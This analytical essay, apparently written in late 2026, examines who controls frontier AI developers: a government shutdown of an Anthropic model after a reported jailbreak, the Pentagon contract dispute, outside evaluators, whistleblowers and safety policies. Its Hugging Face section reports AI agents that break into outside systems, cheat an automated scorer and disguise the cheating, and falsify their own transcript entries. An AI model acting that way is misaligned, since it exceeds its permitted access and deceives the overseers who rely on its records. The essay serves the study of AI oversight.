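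Sacks gave the administration's version the next day, saying that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reported that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness". A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access.

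Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow weakness. The company had since seen what it believed to be the underlying report, and said it found only minor results that other public models could match. It said later tests showed that even much weaker models could reproduce them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. Anthropic had chosen to show her the report, so she is not an entirely neutral judge.

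These arguments are partly about different things. Anthropic's evidence covers what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, while officials also had to worry about what a more determined attacker might get, given what Mythos can do without safeguards. The harmless result of one bypass is weak evidence that another would be harmless too. On the other hand, Anthropic had warned at launch that no safeguard is perfect, and it argued that recalling models over narrow flaws would stop new releases across the industry.

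Another official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own security systems. That reason had little to do with Anthropic's conduct, and if it was the real one, a quicker fix by the company might have made no difference.

Amazon's role is hard to interpret because it is a major investor in Anthropic, supplies it with computing power, sells access to Claude through its cloud service, and also develops its own models. Axios reported that Amazon called officials with an urgent report, but Politico's source said Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Amazon would not discuss the conversations but said that governments often seek its advice on security. It stood to lose money from the shutdown, which makes a purely commercial motive less likely. Still, it would be better for reports that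 can trigger a shutdown to come from someone without Amazon's stakes in the result.

Alternatively, the government may have been punishing Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models without the company's restrictions. Fortune (2026) reported that some critics took this view within a day. The earlier quarrel makes it plausible, and may explain why neither side trusted the other on 12 June. But punishment alone would not easily explain the administration's actions, since it had a specific report from a credible company and lifted the controls while the quarrel with the Pentagon was still in court.

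### What Anthropic promised in exchange

Fortune (2026) reported that senior technical staff from Anthropic travelled to Washington that weekend. Over the next two weeks the company trained a new safety filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests than the old one did, which disrupts some ordinary programmers' work. Anthropic says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

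The government relaxed the controls in two stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic restore Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to a set of American organisations. Mythos 5 came back first because officials could approve its users. On 30 June, after 18 days of controls, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations while Anthropic negotiated wider access.

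Lutnick's letter recorded several promises. Anthropic would look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on standards for future models, and report malicious activity, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. In its own announcement Anthropic promised more:

- For models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, chosen government bodies would get early access to both the model and its safeguards, with Anthropic's staff on hand to help test them.

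- The company would tell officials quickly about significant ways round its safeguards, and let them test the repairs.

- It would set up teams to work on government research priorities and give them a share of its computing power.

- It would help to develop a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

It is hard to say how much of this was a concession, because Anthropic describes the list as a mixture of new proposals and work it was already doing, and it had already been through nearly two years of government testing. But Hindustan Times reports that Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. A company that abandons a voluntary promise usually risks only some embarrassment, whereas Anthropic could now also lose its best product.

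### The request to OpenAI

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June, Sam Altman said the company would first release its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, as a preview to administration-approved partners and make it more widely available later. Ghaffary and Eastland's *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* describes this as a response to government pressure. OpenAI complied but said "we don't believe" such a process should become the norm, or the "long-term default", as quoted in Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*.

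The government said it was concerned about the model's advanced capabilities. Nobody had reported a failure of the model's safeguards, so the request was closer to ordinary pre-release licensing than the action against Fable. The request had no evident legal force. OpenAI might have complied even without Anthropic's example, because it wanted good relations with the administration and could present a limited launch as caution. But it had just seen its rival's best models disappear within hours of a refusal. Its decision fits a prediction made two weeks earlier by a person familiar with the Fable order, who told Axios that the order amounted to a "de-facto licensing regime" because companies would no longer defy the White House.

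### The Pentagon as a customer

The supply-chain dispute began before Mythos, so it is not evidence of how a capability shock shifts control. It concerns a different power, which any large customer has to some degree. A buyer can demand changes to a product, refuse to buy it, and sometimes tell its other suppliers not to use it.

According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government and signed a $200 million contract that July. In September it insisted on having the model for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon considered even these unnecessary because existing laws and military policies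 already covered them, according to Canadian Lawyer's *US appeals court blocks Anthropic’s request for relief from defence department’s advance*. Both sides could therefore accept the same limits in principle and still disagree about who should enforce them. If the restrictions were removed from the contract, Anthropic could no longer use them to object to a particular use, and the Pentagon's own lawyers would decide what was lawful.

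Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday 27 February to agree, and it refused. That day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth declared that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company (Venable, *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns*, 2026). Neither cited a law, according to *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026). Taken literally, Hegseth's ban would have covered Amazon and Google, which sell to the military and supply much of Anthropic's computing power. That could have hurt Anthropic far more than losing a $200 million contract.

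The formal action in March was narrower. The Pentagon ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them on Pentagon work. It relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge the use of each in a different court.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or subvert a system | Sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
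| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington, D.C. |
| First ruling | 26 March: suspends the designation | 8 April: leaves it in force |
| Main ruling | 27 August: finds it unlawful | 25 September: upholds it, 2 to 1 |

Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found in March that the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for criticising it in the press. She called this "classic illegal First Amendment retaliation", according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In August she set aside the first supply-chain risk designation, holding that an honest supplier enforcing its contract terms was not the saboteur the law describes.

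The judges in Washington were interpreting a broader law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains Claude not to perform certain tasks, and that the Pentagon could reasonably fear Anthropic would use the same method to block tasks the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than why. The majority also rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

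If the majority's reading stands, it will affect other frontier developers besides Anthropic, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, and under this reading such training can count as manipulation of the product. The trade association CCIA criticised the ruling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening the law and leaving contractors uncertain. The Pentagon would still have to find a significant security risk. The law applies to what the government and its contractors buy, so a developer could avoid the problem by not selling to them.

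On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, if necessary by the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor. The former CIA director Leon Panetta supported the request (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*), and the government opposed it on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because it has overturned three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. The court had not announced a decision when Morse wrote on 20 November.

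The Pentagon has so far failed to get what it originally wanted from Anthropic, which kept both restrictions and still went ahead with its listing. Canadian Lawyer reports that Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms, so the military could replace Claude. Having several suppliers lets a customer do without one that refuses its terms, but doesn't give it control over that supplier.

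### How far control passed to the state

The Commerce Department had far more success in June. Its order made a commercial product unavailable to everyone within hours, which no board, trust or shareholder had done to a frontier model. Officials showed they were willing to use an existing power in a new way, since the order relied on the export control statute Congress had passed in 2018 and gave the department no new formal power.

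It is uncertain whether the law allowed this. The statute covers software and technology, and the department can impose a licence requirement on one company by letter. But Fable's users never received a copy of the model. They sent requests to Anthropic's computers and got answers, and the department had previously advised cloud companies that letting foreigners use software this way does not count as exporting it. Ghaffary and Eastland note that the order raised legal questions about using export controls to regulate access to AI models. Anthropic complied and negotiated instead of taking those questions to court.

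Anthropic had good reason not to sue. The statute exempts most export control decisions from the usual rules for challenging a federal agency, and judges are reluctant to second-guess the executive on national security. The Pentagon case took more than six months to reach its main rulings, whereas negotiation brought Fable back in under three weeks. Anthropic was also preparing its stock market listing and was unlikely to want its best model offline for months. A developer in that position may obey an order that it might eventually defeat in court, which gives the government effective control even if its formal control is doubtful.

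The controls were temporary. Lutnick reserved the right to bring them back, which could last longer, but he or a successor can easily drop it, and a president can revoke the June order with a signature. All of these are less durable than a statute or the contract that binds OpenAI to California's attorney general. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

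Whether the government treated developers equally is harder to judge. It required a licence only for Anthropic's models, although Anthropic says that rival models could do everything in Amazon's report. An official told Axios that no other model was as dangerous as Mythos, and that any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration. The request about GPT-5.6 supports this explanation, since within weeks the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, to limit its next advanced model. But OpenAI learned of the government's wishes before a full launch, while Anthropic had to withdraw a product after three days on the market. The difference might reflect bias, or just that OpenAI agreed when officials asked.

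Officials were also slow to give reasons. Anthropic says that Lutnick's first letter did not specify the security concern, and the public learned of it mostly through anonymous remarks and posts on social media. Secrecy can be justified while a detailed explanation might help attackers exploit the flaw, but it is harder to justify afterwards. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026). Diversion means controlled goods reaching people who should not have them. Readers cannot tell from that phrase how high the risk was, or how far it had to fall before he would lift the controls.

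The government's case is strongest on speed. Officials received a warning about a model with exceptional hacking ability, asked its maker to withdraw it, and acted within a day when the company refused. A procedure with hearings and published criteria could have left the model online for weeks, and if Amazon's finding had been as serious as officials feared, the damage would have occurred before they could act. A company about to sell shares is also a poor judge of whether its main product is safe. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, made a similar point, saying that some things matter more than revenue and a pre-listing valuation.

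Anthropic wanted Congress to provide this power through a transparent, fair process based on technical facts. Such a process could include an emergency order, provided officials had to justify it soon afterwards to someone who could overrule them. The Commerce Department already employed the people best placed to do the technical work. Its researchers had worked with Anthropic on pre-release testing. But according to published accounts, calls from other companies did more to bring about the order than anything the researchers found.

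## Who learns what happened: outside investigators and employees

Amazon's report triggered the shutdown of Fable 5 because it gave officials information they did not have. Whoever decides what boards, regulators and courts learn, and when, has some control over the outcome, even with no right to decide it. At a frontier developer, management usually makes those disclosure decisions. Outside investigators and employees can also disclose information, as both did after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

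### The order of disclosure

AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks on their own. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

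Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew it was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to find out whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. One of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert on 19 July. The company found evidence implicating its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Hugging Face published a technical account on 29 July, and on 26 August OpenAI released a 37-page report alongside a 91-page one by outside investigators.

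Authorities are just as uninformed when a company misses an incident as when it hides one. OpenAI did not notice the attack in the first few days, so it could not have told a regulator about it then. It later conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

Hugging Face could announce the attack because it was the victim. OpenAI's agents had also been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and had compromised some of the company's own systems. Those events had no outside victim, and OpenAI staff described them publicly only on 5 August, at the Black Hat security conference. A reporting system that relied on victims would miss events like these, even though they may give the earliest warning.

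### What METR and Redwood could examine

OpenAI invited the outside investigators: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of the AI safety nonprofit METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of Redwood Research, also an AI safety nonprofit. It also brought in advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check key findings, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

On 28 July METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wanted AI companies to log their agents' misbehaviour systematically, and wanted independent researchers to investigate the worst cases or at least review the company's work. On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation limited to seven questions. Six closely resembled questions in METR's proposal, and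 OpenAI added one about whether the test had encouraged the misbehaviour.

The agreement excluded some questions METR had wanted to ask, including whether the attack was part of a wider pattern and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. The investigators could therefore explain what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI should have prevented it.

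The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because the company invited them back twice when the data proved inadequate. On the first two visits, they worked from about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. For the third visit, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. These transcripts included the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work.

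To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

The most useful finding from Wijk and colleagues was that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Press reports had said the agents broke in to steal the answers to a test, but the investigation found that they had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. An investigator with only the victim's records would have struggled to discover the motive, because the evidence was in the agents' reasoning.

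The investigators couldn't run the model that did most of the damage. OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and trust that it was complete. At least 7% of the transcripts contained entries that the agents had deliberately falsified. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler ones.

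The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, spending roughly $400,000 in free credits. The same model had taken part in the attack, and its analysis often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed.

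METR took no payment from OpenAI. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important. They noted one important removal, about how the internal model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators made some changes to its emphasis and tone.

Readers on the forum LessWrong were divided over the report. One argued that no other industry would call such an investigation independent, because OpenAI could edit the result and refuse to invite the investigators back. Another objected to the investigation's narrow range of questions and dates, though a reply pointed out that OpenAI had twice extended the visit.

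The criticism of the scope seems stronger than the criticism of the editing. Although OpenAI had the right to redact the report, it let the investigators publish very embarrassing findings, including the number of agents involved. But the investigators could not answer questions that the agreement excluded, however skilled and candid they were.

### Embedded evaluators

Investigations begin after an incident, but embedded evaluators are supposed to learn about problems early enough to prevent one. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving such evaluators access, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

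OpenAI had already tried this on a small scale from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine its monitoring system, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they were accompanied on site and their OpenAI devices stayed in the building. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report on the flaws they found, and a broad summary was published in October. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had removed from the summary, and they had not verified its fixes.

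A right to disclose redactions is worth more than it may seem. Suppose one evaluation in five finds something serious, and the developer removes half of those findings. It also removes harmless trade secrets from one in ten of the other reports. If the evaluators may not mention any removals, a reader who sees no bad news should put the probability that they found something serious at

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8} \approx 11\%.$$

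If they may mention removals, a report with no bad news and no notice of a removal means that they found nothing serious. A report with no bad news but with such a notice means that the probability is

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.5}{0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 56\%.$$

The figures are invented. The reader still doesn't know what the developer removed, but a board or regulator would know which reports to ask about.

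Anthropic's arrangement with METR includes this right. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems nearly as well as it does. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal tools, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have.

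Only METR has the highest level of access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* explains that evaluators at the middle level see less but can publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

OpenAI's terms vary by evaluator. On 16 November it announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, Transluce will examine OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire studies the inner workings of models.

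| Arrangement | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face investigation | About 1,300 transcripts, message board records and nine researchers, but not the main model | Full report; OpenAI could remove non-public information, and investigators could disclose important removals |
| OpenAI: pilot review of monitoring | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | Broad summary; evaluators could not disclose removals |
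| Anthropic: METR | Similar to that of the company's risk assessment teams | No approval needed; Anthropic can request removals in narrow categories, and METR can describe them |
| OpenAI: Apollo | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers, over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can request removals of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
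| OpenAI: Transluce | Selected models and alignment tests, over six weeks | No public results about models used only inside OpenAI |

METR will examine misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so thezvi thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than outside scrutiny. He also points out that the evaluators cannot access Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

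OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, and they may well do so. They fall well short of Altman's promise, but the company calls them a first phase and could still expand them.

Even Anthropic's more generous access does not guarantee that the public will see the evidence. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk freely but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

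METR disclosed the redactions and listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss. But Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than press accounts of the October arrangement described. Separate terms may have applied. Either way, readers have to rely largely on METR's judgment of evidence they can't see.

The companies have reasons to be careful. An evaluator who moves to a rival could take valuable research along, and publishing a powerful training method could make the race between developers more dangerous. METR itself disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. These are good reasons to restrict copying and publication, but weaker reasons to stop evaluators from checking whether a company keeps its promises.

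### Access by invitation and access by right

METR had to negotiate for access, but the Alabama attorney general's office used a subpoena, a legal order to hand over evidence. The office sent it to OpenAI in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI could ask a court to narrow the order, but it could not limit the state to seven questions on its own.

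State lawyers would still have trouble interpreting transcripts that run to millions of words. METR and Redwood have the expertise to interpret them but no right to see them. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, so it can afford to refuse developers' money. But only the developers can grant the access it needs, which gives it a reason not to offend them.

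Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. An American bank cannot remove its examiners, but the examiners keep most of their findings confidential. METR can publish far more than they can, but it has no comparable legal right to stay.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes in the United States, can enter premises, examine records and issue subpoenas, and it publishes its findings. Manufacturers contribute their expertise, but they need the board's permission to release information from the investigation. In 2018 the board removed Tesla from an investigation of a fatal car crash for releasing information too early, though Tesla said it had chosen to withdraw. At OpenAI, by contrast, the investigators needed the company's consent to publish non-public information.

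The European Union can legally obtain some of this information. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models and appoint independent experts to help. Its enforcement powers apply from August 2026. But the Act largely excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could have examined the prototype behind most of the July attack.

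### Employees speak out

Employees often know about a problem before any outsider could. In July, after the Hugging Face attack, staff at the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking for AI development to slow down so that safety research could catch up. More than 1,100 people had signed it at launch. In *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, thezvi reports that Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI employee who signed the letter, later put the total at 1,386 and guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at frontier developers.

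The METR and Redwood report strengthened the staff's campaign. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, found it shocking, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Days later he resigned publicly, warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. Amodei and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing, and both promised to admit embedded evaluators. Coxon's resignation was probably not the only cause, but the sequence suggests that outside investigators and employees can strengthen each other, since the report gave the staff evidence and the staff made the report harder for executives to ignore.

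David Robinson, who led work on safety transparency at OpenAI, left after more than three years and criticised the company in *The Atlantic*. He argued that OpenAI mostly fixes safety problems after they appear, with far less backup and rigour than a nuclear plant or an airline (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company's safety culture is broken*). He thought he should have stayed to fight for a different approach, but said the company's speed made this nearly impossible.

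People who resign can speak more freely, but they stop learning what the company is doing, and they can resign only once. The warnings Mills reported in late November were valuable in a different way because they came from people at Anthropic and OpenAI who still knew about unreleased models. Some staff wanted training stopped altogether.

None of this matched the pressure OpenAI's staff put on its board in 2023. The signatories of the 2026 letter were a much smaller share of the workforce, and they asked governments to act rather than threatening to resign. An executive could publicly agree with them without changing what the company trained next.

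### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed Wang, a programme manager, and two other members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. All three were known for speaking openly about their concerns.

Korbak says OpenAI told him orally that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, according to The Indian Express (2026). Balesni says OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*).

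Wang says the stated reason for her firing was that she had opened an executive's email. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports her explanation that OpenAI had given her access for recruiting and had not removed it when she asked.

On 8 October the three sent a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies, including its Safety and Security Committee. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to cut back its work with METR. They asked the company to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

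The company's research leaders replied the next day that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They also said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter described. OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the misconduct went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company gave no further details of the misconduct.

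Later in October, it emerged that OpenAI had begun looking for a leaker after The Information published an article on 1 September about a new technique in its Astra model. Hindustan Times reports that investigators asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies it, and METR has since hired him.

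Balesni had sent Greenblatt a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that make a model's reasoning unreadable. Balesni says OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it and that he removed the company's secrets first. OpenAI says Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it did not object to Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong.

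These details partly support both accounts. OpenAI was investigating a real leak, and found employees using an unapproved app to talk to someone it suspected. But it has published no evidence that any of the three gave away a secret, and they say they never received a written explanation. The accounts could both be true, since OpenAI may have dismissed them for violations it would have overlooked in less outspoken colleagues.

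Such a case would discourage other employees from talking to outsiders even if OpenAI could justify every dismissal, because an engineer who doesn't know which conversation with METR broke the rules has good reason to avoid all of them. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns.

Anthropic tells its staff to share information with METR, except for certain categories such as model architectures. At OpenAI, Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless the company formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The confirmation requirement keeps careless remarks from being published as findings, but it also lets management delay or weaken accurate findings.

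### What whistleblower law protects

California's SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another such employee who can investigate or correct the problem. A developer may not punish them for reporting or use a contract to prevent it.

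To be protected for reporting, an employee must reasonably believe either that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for reports and regularly update their officers and directors on those reports, which should make it harder for a warning to stop with one manager.

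If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees because they rarely have direct proof of their employer's motives.

But METR, journalists and the public are not on the list of people they may report to. If OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his conversations with METR, SB 53 would probably not help him. He would have a better claim if it dismissed him for warning his superiors that they were losing the ability to monitor AI agents. But a court would have to accept that the danger was specific and substantial, which may be hard for a researcher to show when the worry is about where AI designs are heading.

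Other laws fill some of the gaps. California already protected employees in any industry who tell the authorities or a superior about what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law, but many risky decisions about AI are legal. The state also limits employers' ability to punish employees for political activity, which might include signing a petition for government action. In the European Union, workers who report violations of the AI Act can be protected when they go public if official channels fail to act or the public is in imminent danger.

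### Influence without a right to insist

Evaluators saw more in December 2026 than before the July attack. OpenAI kept working with METR, although the dismissed researchers had feared it would stop. Their public warning may have helped, because cutting METR off after it would have looked like an admission. The prediction that outsiders would gain access for inspection before they gained the power to stop training has been correct so far.

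But no inspection has yet continued after a company seriously tried to end it. When evaluators wanted more than OpenAI was willing to offer, the company usually got its way, as it did over the scope of METR's work. Balesni says he saw outside assessors bargaining for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already made the promise in public. That promise led to negotiations but gave the assessors no way to enforce better terms.

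Management can't cancel employees' legal right to report some dangers. Where that right doesn't apply, employees' influence depends on how many act together and how hard they would be to replace. OpenAI could dismiss three safety researchers and still build models, but in 2023 its directors faced losing nearly all the company's employees.

Outside evaluators have even less to rely on once their contracts expire. Apollo's engagement lasts four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. OpenAI and Transluce say they intend to begin a second, broader assessment in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

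## Who can rewrite or suspend a safety commitment

Even an evaluator with full access can only check a developer against promises the developer is usually free to change. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its promise to stop training models it could not make safe. OpenAI suspended training twice between then and November, when Anthropic announced that it had delayed its next model, apparently without any rule requiring it to.

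### How a safety commitment binds

Unlike a contract, a safety commitment usually has no other party who can sue to enforce it. The developer writes the commitment, and its staff judge whether a model complies. For years, a breach would have done the company little harm beyond damaging its reputation and its employees' goodwill.

California's SB 53 lets the state's attorney general seek fines of up to $1 million per violation when one of the largest developers breaks its own published framework. Anthropic raised more than $90 billion in its share offering, so the fine alone is unlikely to deter it, though a court case might.

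The law lets developers amend their frameworks without anybody's consent, but a developer that makes a material change must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore holds a company to a promise only until the company changes it. It may also encourage vague drafting, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate" measures.

Inside the companies, the rules on amendment and approval differ.

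| | Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.0, 2026) | OpenAI: Preparedness Framework (2025) | Google DeepMind: Frontier Safety Framework (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can amend it | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes; the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An internal safety group recommends changes; the chief executive or a delegate decides | Google, without naming a person or body that has to agree |
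| Who approves a risky model | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate | Internal governance bodies |
| Who can overrule them | The board | The board, and the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee for releases | Google's senior management and Alphabet's board |
| How rivals' conduct matters | A promised delay can end once Anthropic no longer has a significant lead | OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Google's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |

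Anthropic's amendment rule is the most demanding, because its chief executive cannot change the policy alone. The trust has no veto, but it could replace directors who ignored its advice. Management still proposes changes, and Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, became Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024. At OpenAI, the chief executive can change a rule that blocks a launch he wants, unless the board stops him.

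All three policies depend partly on what rivals do. Before relaxing a requirement in response to a rival, OpenAI must confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Developers have also both narrowed and expanded the set of dangers their safety policies cover. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under its framework. Five months later Google added harmful manipulation to its own framework.

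### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic promised in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if a model became dangerous before the matching safeguards were ready. In the AI Now Institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, co-executive director Sarah Myers West summarized this as a promise to stop building its tools if the company believed they had outgrown its ability to control them.

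Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced this with a narrower promise. If Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, it will delay development and deployment until it can make that argument or loses its lead. The company also promised to publish regular risk reports and a list of safety goals that outsiders can measure it against. The change came three days before the Pentagon's deadline in the dispute over military use, but that dispute concerned a separate usage policy.

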